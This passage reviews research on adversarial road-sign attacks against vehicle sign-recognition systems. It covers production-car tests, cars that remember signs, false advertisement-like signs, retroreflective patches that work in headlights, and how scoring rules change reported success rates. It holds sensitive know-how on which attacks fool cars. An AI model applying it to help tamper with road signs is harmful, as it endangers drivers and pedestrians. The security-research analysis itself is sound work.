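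Wu and colleagues also simulated the whole drive. The simulated car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. It stopped safely for a clean sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the altered sign and no defence, missed stops increased quickly with speed. At 40 km/h the car still missed more than 10% of stops even when the researchers fully matched the pattern's brightness to its surroundings, which weakens the attack. Running the detector less often made little difference to the undefended car.

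Attacks that make a car see a stop sign where none exists can also fool the detector in many frames without making the car stop. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tested patterns on pedestrians' T-shirts, and in several cases the detector often reported a stop sign but the car did not stop. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* attributes the differences between such attacks in simulation mainly to the range of distances over which they work, since a car that detects the false sign earlier has more time to react.

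*RACF* (2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. A physical vehicle braked for stop signs by itself, in ten trials per condition with two signs in each. Once the detector had found the sign reliably, the researchers used software to paste a patch over it in the camera image, rather than printing a pattern. The patch stayed for between 0.5 and 3 seconds, timed to coincide with braking. They found that success depended mostly on how much of the sign the patch covered, and used patches covering 90 to 100% of it. The test measures what the car does when a sign disappears for a known time, but almost any patch that large would hide a stop sign, whether or not it was adversarial.

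## Tests on production cars that remember a sign

Tests on production cars give one result per pass, which researchers read from the dashboard or the car's internal network. This result is closer to a measure of approach-level success than a count of video frames is, but it shows little about why a pattern worked or failed.

In the largest test of this kind, researchers tried published patterns on four cars, and nearly all the patterns failed on every run. Three of the cars also kept a sign in memory for up to a minute after the researchers hid it. This memory makes it much harder to hide a real sign and easier to plant a false one.

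### A test track near Beer-Sheva

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reported the first test on a commercial sign-recognition system. They worked at Harman, which supplies electronics to carmakers. They altered speed-limit signs because most commercial systems of the time recognised only those. They used only grey patterns, which might pass for wear or sun damage.

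The researchers knew nothing about the software in their test car, so they designed the patterns against two small classifiers of their own, trained on German speed-limit signs. They relied on the patterns transferring to the car and expected fewer than 5% to work.

Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been slow and expensive, so they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen. A camera photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to the side, and a different classifier read the photographs. They scored each pattern as follows:

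score = (views where the clean sign is read correctly and the altered one wrongly) / (views where the clean sign is read correctly)

A view in which even the clean sign was too hard to recognize therefore couldn't count as a success for the attacker. About 100 patterns scored above 0.9. The researchers inspected these by eye and printed a final selection.

They placed the printed signs and some clean ones around a test track in the Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, a top speed more than twice that of the road tests on open models. They varied the car's position in the lane, and the light changed over several hours of driving. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. This consistency suggests that speed had little effect on these signs.

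The 40% success rate covers only signs that had already passed a strict selection, so it doesn't describe the method as a whole. But an attacker could make the same selection and needs only one sign that works.

When shown an altered sign, the car displayed the correct limit, displayed the attacker's limit, did nothing, or stopped recognising any signs for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car stopped recognising signs, but as failed if it did nothing, because ignoring an altered sign is a valid way to deal with it. That makes sense if the software has recognised a fake, but a driver who relies on the display would still miss a real speed limit.

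The freeze also complicates the count. At 50 km/h a car travels more than 800 metres in a minute and may pass several more signs. If one altered sign froze the system, it would not react to the next one, whatever its pattern, and under their rule the researchers would record a failed attack.

### A speed limit that did not appear

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, scored a missing reading the opposite way. They designed the FTE signs that the 2023 simulation used, and are not the Jia group that attacked trackers in 2019. Their test car, an unnamed 2021 model, recognised only speed-limit signs and displayed the limit only after passing the sign.

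The car displayed 40 km/h after passing a clean sign, but not after passing a sign designed to hide the limit or one designed to be read as anything else. The researchers counted both results as successes, but Morgulis and colleagues would have counted them as failures if the display stayed blank.

Jia and colleagues don't say how many times they drove past each sign. A few passes with a blank display would be weak evidence unless the car reliably displayed the clean sign.

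The delayed display appeared after the car had passed the sign, when the camera could no longer see it, so the car must have stored its reading from earlier in the approach. The test couldn't show how long the car would have kept that reading.

The researchers tried only two kinds of altered sign on the 2021 car. For the experiments in sun, in cloud and at night, from up to 30 metres away, they filmed with phones and ran the videos through YOLO v5. A University of Maryland news story, *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system*, describes those experiments as if they had used the car, which makes the car test sound much larger than it was.

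They also filmed their signs from a vehicle moving at 20 to 30 km/h and ran those frames through YOLO v5:

| Purpose of the sign | Frames | Per-frame success |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a 40 km/h limit | 824 | 96.48% |
| Make it read as 60 km/h | 645 | 92.87% |
| Make it read as any other sign | 525 | 90.48% |
| Create a false 5 km/h limit | 630 | 60.48% |

The false sign scored lowest and also transferred badly, working 29% of the time on average on four other detectors, compared with 90% for the hiding sign. Jia and colleagues explain that a false sign has to imitate the features of a sign, while a hiding pattern only has to erase them. By these figures, an attacker who can't examine a car's software would do better to hide a sign than to fake one, but the next test suggested the opposite.

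### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang and four colleagues from the 2023 simulation, joined by Shaoyuan Xie, then tested four production car models from 2023 and 2024. They used three published attack methods, including FTE, on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They drove towards each sign on a rooftop car park at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, and repeated each set-up three times.

The researchers judged each run by what the car displayed when the driver needed the information. A driver needs to know about a stop sign before reaching it, but a speed limit applies from the sign onwards, so a reading that appears just after the car passes is still useful. A late detection can therefore defeat an attack on a speed-limit sign but not one on a stop sign.

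The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. In 28 of them, the attack failed in all three runs. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, it succeeded in all three. The average transfer rate across the 30 combinations was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the papers that introduced the methods.

Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, because a pattern that works on 30% of approaches would fail all three about a third of the time. The failures together are much stronger evidence. If all 28 patterns had worked on even 10% of approaches, the chance of 84 failures in 84 runs would have been about 1 in 7,000. This calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats the runs as independent even though each set of three used the same print and the same car.

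Each of the 30 combinations either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. If every run had independently had the published 51.6% chance of success, about three quarters of the combinations would have had mixed results. A pattern apparently either works on a particular car in particular conditions or doesn't, so repeating the same drive adds less information than trying another car. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that Jia and colleagues' success on one car doesn't generalise to others.

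UC Irvine (2025) presented the study as the first demonstration that coloured stickers on road signs can confuse self-driving vehicles. Morgulis and colleagues had fooled a production car with altered signs six years earlier, although their patterns were grey. The university's claim that the study is the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling brands is better supported. It also mentions Waymo's robotaxis, which the researchers did not test, and warns of emergency braking and speeding. The researchers judged success by the cars' displays, so the runs don't show that any car would have braked or sped up because of a sign.

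### A sign hidden for a minute

To try to explain the failures, the researchers showed each car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds and then hid it for up to 60 seconds. Three of the four cars still remembered it.

Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorization. The car links the sign to a place and keeps it in memory until it has passed that place. It can calculate the remaining distance from its own movement, so it doesn't need to detect the sign again. This helps in ordinary driving, when a lorry may block the view of a sign that the car has already detected.

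The longest tracker memory in the 2023 study was 40 missed frames, or 2 seconds at 20 frames per second. At that frame rate, a car that remembers a sign for 60 seconds keeps it for 1,200 frames. At 30 mph, the car would travel about 800 metres in that time, much farther than in an ordinary approach to a sign.

An attacker therefore can't rely on making the car forget. The SysAdv sign that Wu and colleagues filmed in 2026 fooled their detector only within 12 metres. For a car with this kind of memory, the earlier detections would be enough.

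The memory has the opposite effect on a false sign, because a car that detects one early in the approach remembers it even if the detection is correct in every later frame. In the university's statement, Wang says that this makes a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected" to create.

### Two measures instead of one

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual success rates are misleading for a car that remembers signs, and they propose separate measures for hiding a sign and creating a false one. A pattern that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while one that creates a false sign has to work only once.

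Suppose that there are n such moments, and that pᵢ is the chance that the pattern works at moment i. If the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are:

hiding a sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The first formula multiplies the chances of success, so one weak moment lowers the whole product. The second multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1. A pattern that works half the time at every moment would get the same ordinary score, 50%, for either purpose. With memory, the results are very different:

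| Moments when the car could detect a sign | Hides a real sign | Creates a false sign | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 93.8 points |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.8 points |

The row for five moments matches the gap of at least 93.8 points that Wang and colleagues give as an example. They also warn that an ordinary success rate can differ from the whole system's result by about 50 points. In the last row, the ordinary rate is wrong by almost exactly that much in both directions.

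If hiding a sign is as likely to work at each moment as creating a false one, hiding is never easier over a whole approach, because it has to work at every moment and creating a false sign has to work only once. This holds even if the moments aren't independent. The two are equally hard only when the approach has a single moment, or when the pattern always works at either every moment or none.

The ranking of Jia and colleagues' signs also reverses between the measures. Their hiding sign worked in 96.48% of frames and their false sign in 60.48%. Over 20 independent moments at those rates, the hiding sign would work every time on 49% of approaches, and the false sign would work at least once on practically all of them.

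When the researchers rescored published attacks with their measures, some fell to 6.6% or less. Those attacks may still have had good ordinary scores. A hiding pattern that works 76% of the time at each of ten independent moments works at all ten on only 6.4% of approaches, and many of the detector results from moving cars are near 76%.

A misread sign is harder to score with either formula. If a car reads a 40 km/h sign first as 60 and then as 40, the result depends on whether the software keeps the first reading, replaces it with the latest, or chooses the one with the highest confidence score.

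### How long is a moment?

The formulas' results depend heavily on what counts as a moment. If every frame counts, hiding a sign from a car with memory is almost impossible. Chen and colleagues' "person" sign would fail because Faster R-CNN recognised it in one of 405 frames.

The shortest showing in the memory experiment lasted one second, or 20 frames at 20 frames per second, so the experiment doesn't show that a single frame is enough for a car to remember a sign. The cars may have needed most of that second to store it. If so, they would never store a sign, real or false, that the detector finds only in scattered frames.

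Speed matters much more if each moment lasts a second. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at 5 mph but just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. For a pattern that works half the time, the gap falls from close to 100 points over 13 moments to 50 points over two.

The low speed on the rooftop therefore probably made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. Suppose a pattern hides the sign in 99% of frames, each frame is independent, and a single detection is enough for the car to store the sign. At 5 mph and 20 frames per second, the car captures about 268 frames over those 30 metres, and the pattern hides the sign in all of them on only 7% of approaches. At 30 mph, the car captures about 45 frames, and the pattern succeeds on 64% of approaches.

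Misses in neighbouring frames are correlated, which weakens that effect. The number of distinct views depends more on the distance covered than on the time taken, and the distance is the same at both speeds.

The same correlation also reduces the gap between the two kinds of attack. If a pattern works throughout half of the approaches and not at all on the others, both kinds of attack succeed half the time and the gap disappears. The 93.8-point gap applies to independent moments. In the rooftop runs, every combination gave the same result three times, which suggests that real results can be far from independent, at least between runs.

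### Whether memory explains the failures

Wang and colleagues treat memory as one potential major factor in the low success rate. They inferred it from the cars' behaviour because they couldn't examine the software. The failures could also have occurred because the patterns didn't transfer to the cars' models at all, in which case they would have failed even without memory.

Remembering signs only makes a false sign easier to register, so memory can't explain why a false sign fails. If a car never displayed the false sign, its model must have either not recognized the pattern as a sign or recognized it too briefly for the software to confirm. Poor transfer is the simpler explanation for these failures, and it may well also explain some of the failed attempts to hide a sign.

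Comparing cars with and without memory would separate the two causes better, but only one of the four cars lacked memory. That car may also have had a different camera, a different model and different rules for confirming a sign. A stronger test would use a single car and keep the altered sign covered until the car is close, so that the car can't store a reading early. If a pattern works in this test but fails on a full approach, the likely reason is memory or a successful reading from farther away.

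Even without that comparison, the memory experiment is strong evidence that a high per-frame miss rate is not a danger in itself. It used an ordinary sign and a simple cover, so its result doesn't depend on how well any adversarial pattern transfers.

### False signs that look like advertisements

Two later studies had more success with production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, whose authors include two of the rooftop researchers, presents DiffSign, a method that uses an image generator to produce pictures that look like advertisements or street art to people but that a detector identifies as a particular road sign.

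The researchers tested the pictures on two cars from leading brands. One couldn't recognise stop signs, so they mainly tried to create a false 5 km/h limit. On the other car, they tried a false "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the pictures straight ahead of the car or off to the side, and a researcher in the back seat watched the displays. They made ten passes for each set-up, and the cars displayed the false sign in 97% of passes.

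After each pass, the researchers moved the car away from the site and made sure the car's memory had cleared. Otherwise, they could have counted a sign remembered from one pass as a new success on the next. Any repeated test of a car that remembers signs needs the same precaution, including laps of a track.

The 97% fits the prediction that memory makes false signs easier, but the pictures also transferred better between models than an earlier pattern by Zhao and colleagues. In digital tests on eight detectors, the DiffSign stop sign worked 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for the earlier pattern. The earlier pattern worked 98.6% of the time on the detector it was designed for, but less than 5% of the time on most of the others. The DiffSign researchers write that they don't understand why their pictures transfer so well, and that two cars and two types of sign are a narrow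 basis for general conclusions.

Even a weak false sign could fool a car that remembers signs. DiffSign's worst result at any distance was on YOLO v4, which reported the false stop sign only 17% of the time from 25 to 30 metres away. If a car had ten independent chances at that rate and needed only one detection, it would register the sign about 84% of the time. It would still be far enough away to brake, which is what a false stop sign is meant to make it do.

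A picture counts as this kind of attack only if people don't take it for a real sign, because otherwise the car classifies it much as a driver would. When the researchers asked 121 people whether each image contained a real stop sign, about 21% said yes for the DiffSign picture, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

### Patches that work in the headlights

In the second study, *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) tried to disrupt real signs, which should be the harder task on a car with memory. They used patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. By day, a white patch on a white part of the sign is hard to notice. At night, an approaching car's headlights light it up and change how the sign looks on camera.

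The patch attack succeeded 60% of the time on a 2024 Toyota Yaris and 75% of the time on a 2024 Nissan E-Note. The cars, signs and lighting all differed from those in the rooftop tests, so these higher rates don't contradict the earlier failures. They do show that patches can disrupt a production car's recognition of a real sign.

Darkness may help the attacker get around the memory, because a car can't store an early, correct reading if it can't see the sign before its headlights reach it. By then the patch is working, so the memory would hold the wrong reading or nothing. The attacker would lose this advantage at dusk, when the camera can still see the sign by daylight. In outdoor tests with YOLO v5, the patch on a stop sign worked 41.5% of the time at 1,170 lux, 85.9% at 900 lux and 100% at 530 lux, about ten minutes before sunset. A patch on a speed-limit sign worked more than 90% of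 the time even at 4,000 lux.

The patches on stop signs also became less effective at close range against systems in which a detector finds the sign and a separate classifier reads it. At steep angles, less light reaches the patch. Tsuruoka and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a car less than 15 metres away should already have decided whether to stop. That holds for a stop sign at ordinary road speeds, but the same weakness would be more serious on a speed-limit sign, because a correct reading in the last few metres would still reach the driver in time.

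### What manufacturers have said

None of this work, the university's statement about the rooftop tests included, contains a public response from a carmaker. DiffSign doesn't name the brands it tested, so that the companies could deal with the weakness first, which is normal practice in security research. Without the names, an outsider can't tell whether the cars in different studies run the same sign-recognition software, or retest them after an update.

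## How the scoring rule changes the result of one approach

Two people can run the same video through the same detector and report opposite results because they score it differently. One might count the frames in which the detector missed the sign, while the other checks whether a tracker would have confirmed the sign before the car had to brake. Neither has made a mistake, but their success rates can't be compared.

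### Seven scoring rules

Researchers have used or proposed these rules for attacks meant to hide a sign:

- Share of frames missed: the number of frames in which the detector misses the sign, divided by all frames.
- Share corrected for the clean sign: the same share, minus the share of frames in which the detector misses a clean sign on the same road.
- Majority vote: at each frame, the software goes by what the detector found in most of the last 11 frames (the 11 is a choice).
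- Tracker: the attack fails once the detector finds the sign in four frames in a row.
- One detection remembered: the attack fails if the detector finds the sign in any frame at all.
- Longest unbroken miss: the largest number of consecutive frames in which the detector misses the sign.
- Missed until the braking point: the attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign in every frame up to the braking point, whatever happens later.

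Four of the seven rules give a yes or a no. The two shares and the longest miss are quantities, so someone still has to decide how large a value is dangerous.

### Two invented approaches

In this example, two approaches each last 60 frames, with the braking point at frame 50. At 30 mph and 20 frames per second, the car would be about 48 metres from the sign at frame 1, 15 metres at frame 50 and 8 metres at frame 60.

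In approach A, the detector finds the sign only in frames 41 to 44. In approach B, it finds the sign in frames 1 to 3, misses it in frames 4 to 6, and keeps alternating every three frames. On the same road, the detector misses a clean sign in 12 of 60 frames.

| Rule | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames missed | 93% | 50% |
| Corrected for the clean sign | 73 points | 30 points |
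| Majority vote over 11 frames | Never finds the sign | Changes every three frames; no sign at frame 50 |
| Tracker needing four in a row | Confirms the sign at frame 44 | Never confirms the sign |
| One detection remembered | Attack fails at frame 41 | Attack fails at frame 1 |
| Longest unbroken miss | 40 frames | 3 frames |
| Missed until the braking point | No, attack fails | No, attack fails |

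The tracker confirms the sign in A from 19 metres away, in time to brake, but never confirms the sign in B. A count of missed frames would still make the sign in A look nearly twice as dangerous.

If the detector misses every fourth frame, it finds the sign 75% of the time, but a tracker that needs four detections in a row never confirms it. In a 60-frame approach, a miss rate anywhere between 25% and 93% doesn't by itself determine whether this tracker confirms the sign. In the July 2017 paper, Lu and colleagues reasoned that a car's controller will usually decide correctly because the detector gets most frames right. This reasoning holds for a majority vote, but not for every tracker.

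The result of the vote also depends on how many frames it covers, which is an arbitrary choice. Over 11 frames, the four detections in A are never a majority, because there are always at least seven misses. Over seven frames, they can be a majority, and the software reports a sign from frame 44 to frame 47.

Scoring by the longest miss ranks the approaches in the wrong order for a car with this tracker, because approach A's 40 missed frames end about 22 metres from the sign, which leaves the car time to brake.

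The memory rule and the braking-point rule agree for both approaches. They would disagree if the four detections in A came at frames 51 to 54. A car that remembers signs could then show the stop sign on its dashboard before passing it, but it could no longer stop in time.

The tracker row also covers only confirmation. Trackers drop a sign after enough misses, and the three pairs of settings that Wang and colleagues list give three different outcomes:

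| Tracker settings | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo: 4 to confirm, 6 to drop | Confirmed at frame 44, dropped at frame 50 | Never confirmed |
| Autoware: 3 to confirm, 5 to drop | Confirmed at frame 43, dropped at frame 49 | Confirmed at frame 3, never dropped |
| Research tracker: 4 to confirm, 40 to drop | Confirmed at frame 44, kept to the end | Never confirmed |

With Autoware's settings, B becomes the safe approach. A becomes doubtful, because the tracker loses the sign one frame before the braking point. A car that commits to stopping when the tracker confirms the sign would stop, but one that waits until the braking point to decide would not.

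### Subtracting the clean sign

Correcting for the clean sign doesn't change the order of A and B, but it can change the conclusion drawn from a real experiment. At 1.5 metres in the laboratory part of the July 2017 study, YOLO missed 73% of the prints altered by the iterative method and 72% of the clean prints, so the attack would look strong only without the correction.

Lu and colleagues express this as a relative detection rate, which is the detection rate for altered prints divided by the rate for clean ones. Here it is 27/28, or 96%. For the L-BFGS prints it is 118%, because the detector found five more altered prints than clean ones. With 100 prints of each kind, that difference is probably noise.

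The relative rate also helps with the prints altered by the fast sign method to mislead a classifier. For these prints, the destruction rate couldn't show whether the pattern was stronger or the software was worse at recognising any stop sign. The relative rate fell from 70% at half a metre to 23% at 1.5 metres, so the pattern seems to have worked better from farther away. However, the 1.5-metre figure is based on only 30 prints, of which the software recognised about nine when clean and about two when altered. Lu and colleagues accept the exception and write that a pattern works best at some particular distance, which need not be the closest.

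### Rescoring ShapeShifter's "person" video

For a 405-frame video of the ShapeShifter sign designed to be labelled "person", Chen and colleagues report 190 frames labelled "person", 214 with no detection and one labelled "stop sign". The attack therefore succeeds in 190 frames if only "person" labels count, but in 404 if every frame without a "stop sign" label counts.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
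| Attacker's label, as a share of all frames | 47% |
| Attacker's label, as a share of frames with a detection | 99.5% |
| Share of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign | 99.8% |
| The same, corrected for the clean sign | 99.8 points |
| Majority vote | Attack succeeds |
| Tracker needing four in a row | Attack succeeds |
| One detection remembered | Attack fails |
| Longest unbroken miss | Between 202 and 404 frames |
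| Missed until the braking point | Unknown |

The second row uses the rule that Sitawarin and colleagues chose for their own drives. This rule leaves out frames with no detection, so the result changes from 190 of 405 frames to 190 of 191. It is a reasonable way to measure how the software labels a sign it has detected, but it can't show how often a car would detect a person at the roadside.

The memory rule reverses the verdict because of a single frame, which may be too brief for a real car to store the sign.

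Applying the braking-point rule requires knowing which frame contained that one detection, which Chen and colleagues don't report. At the speed of the drive, about 8 mph, a car can stop within roughly a metre, so the detection would have come in time unless it fell in the last seven frames or so. At 30 mph, a detection in the last 100 frames would come too late.

In the other two ShapeShifter videos, the detector never reported the altered sign as a stop sign, so the attack succeeds under all seven scoring rules. These results depend less on the scoring rule than those of any other detector road test covered so far.

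### What unpublished positions leave open

Most papers publish only total frame counts, which are enough to calculate the share of frames in which the attack succeeded or to take a vote over the whole video. Scoring with a tracker, by the longest run of missed frames, or by the result at the braking point requires knowing the order of the frames.

Eykholt and colleagues report that YOLO v2 missed the sign in 146 of 230 frames in their outdoor sticker test, but they don't give the order of the misses. The longest unbroken miss could be anything from 2 frames, if the detections were evenly spread, to 146, so a tracker might have confirmed the sign early, late or never. A frame-by-frame record of detections would have resolved this. The researchers do say that detections became frequent as the sign left the view, which suggests a long early miss, but they give no frame numbers.

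Some researchers report the result for the best stretch of a video instead. *Seeing isn't Believing* did this for 100-frame windows, and *TPatch* (2024) for windows of 50, 100 and 150 frames. *TPatch* tests a printed pattern that works only when the camera image is blurred in a particular way. The attacker causes this blur by aiming ultrasound at the camera's motion sensor. A small test vehicle drove towards the pattern from about 15 metres away, mostly at 5 km/h, and each video had about 300 frames.

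The score depends heavily on the choice of window. One pattern, designed to make Faster R-CNN detect a nonexistent object, succeeded in 100% of the best 50 frames, 90% of the best 100 and 64% of the best 150. Its success rate over the whole video could be anywhere from 32% to 64%. Scoring the best window is fair for attacks that create a false object, but it overstates the success of attacks that try to hide a sign.

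A fixed window also makes speed appear to affect the result. The 150-frame score in *TPatch* fell at 15 km/h, which the paper attributes to the smaller number of frames. At that speed the vehicle covers the distance in just over three seconds, or about 97 frames, too few for a 150-frame window. The 50-frame score for hiding a stop sign stayed at 100% at every speed tested.

### Why frames can't count as independent trials

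It is tempting to treat a miss rate as the chance of a miss in each frame and calculate the rest. Indoors, YOLO v2 missed the stickered sign in 85% of frames. If each frame were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all of 100 frames would be

0.85¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000088

or about once in 11 million approaches. Under the memory rule, such a sign would practically never work. Under the tracker rule it would nearly always work, because four detections in a row would turn up in only about 4% of approaches.

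Real misses cluster by distance. At the miss rates that Wang and colleagues measured for the stickers against YOLO v2, a hundred misses in a row would be common beyond 25 metres if the car moved slowly enough, but very unlikely between 10 and 5 metres.

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested three driving systems built on vision-language models and found that failures clustered, lasting 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average. The paper concludes that requiring agreement over three to five frames would not stop such attacks.

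An average run of seven missed frames indicates clustering only if the overall failure rate is clearly below 85%, because independent misses at a rate p come in runs that average 1/(1 − p) frames, which is 6.7 frames at 85%. The conclusion about filters also depends on which filter is used, since a tracker that keeps an object for up to 40 consecutive missed frames would not lose it during a run of average length.

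### When a different rule reverses a ranking

Wang and colleagues tested three published designs for hiding a stop sign, each on the detector it was made for and on six others. They scored the designs by average miss rate and by their own measure for a car that remembers signs.

| Design | Own detector, average miss rate | Own detector, with memory | Six others, average miss rate | Six others, with memory |
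|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

By average miss rate, every design works best on the detector it was made for. When the score includes memory, Eykholt and colleagues' stickers and FTE do better on other detectors, because one stretch of road where the attack is weak is enough to ruin the score. The stickers are weak between 5 and 10 metres on YOLO v2, and FTE is weak between 15 and 20 metres on YOLO v5, where the detector missed the sign only 3.1% of the time.

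FTE's weak stretch comes before the braking point at 30 mph, so a car that sees the sign there can still stop. The stickers' weak stretch comes after that point, when even a car at 25 mph should already be braking. The stickers' low score with memory is therefore accurate for a dashboard display but understates the risk of a missed stop.

The scores with memory are also averages over three speeds and over assumed storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. For the stickers, the formula gives about 20% at 35 mph if the car needs 1 second to store a sign, and almost zero if it needs 0.05 seconds. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows which of these is closer to the actual storage time.

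### Counting approaches

Because missed detections cluster, experiments should report the number of approaches in which the car failed to detect the sign in time. Frame-by-frame results are still useful for showing where in an approach detection failed.

Counting each approach, rather than each frame, as one trial makes most of the published evidence much weaker. If the 405 frames of the "person" video were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from 98.6% to almost 100%. Counted as one successful approach out of one, the same video is compatible with a sign that works on as few as 2.5% of approaches. To show with 95% confidence that a sign works on at least 90% of approaches, an experimenter would need 29 successful approaches in a row, which should also vary in light, lane position and speed.

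The table lists the main cases, the rule behind each published result and what another rule would change.

| Test | Rule used | Published result | Under another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, July 2017 drive | Comparison with clean prints | Detector found both about equally well | Probably no change, but distances are missing |
| Evtimov and colleagues, rectangular stickers | Attacker's label, share of sampled frames | 84.8% | Near 100% if the last 5 feet don't count; failure if the car remembers one correct reading |
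| Lu and colleagues, December 2017, third pattern | Detection rate beside a clean sign | 37% against 74% | Failure if the car remembers one detection; tracker result unknown |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers outdoors | Share of frames missed | 63.5% | Success by majority over the whole video; failure with memory; tracker result unknown |
| Chen and colleagues, "person" sign | Attacker's label; stop sign missed | 47%; 99.8% | Failure if the car remembers one detection |
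| Chen and colleagues, other two signs | Stop sign missed | 100% | No change under any of the seven rules |
| *Seeing isn't Believing*, straight road at 30 km/h | Share of frames missed | 72% | A stop or a missed stop, depending on where the detections came |
| Wang and colleagues, stickers on YOLO v2 | Simulated car passes the stop line | 0% of runs | Looks effective by frames missed (71.2%), but only 5 points above the clean sign |
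| *TPatch*, hiding a stop sign | Best 50, 100 or 150 frames | 96–100% | Result for the whole approach unknown |
| Cao and colleagues, pattern on a person | Longest unbroken miss | 69 frames | Possibly as low as 22% by share of frames missed |
| Wang and colleagues, four production cars | Dashboard display on each pass | 6.7% | Frame-based rules don't apply, because the cars show no frame-by-frame output |
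| *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* | Missed at stated distances | Missed at 25 and 20 metres | At 30 mph, detection between 20 and 15 metres could still allow a stop |
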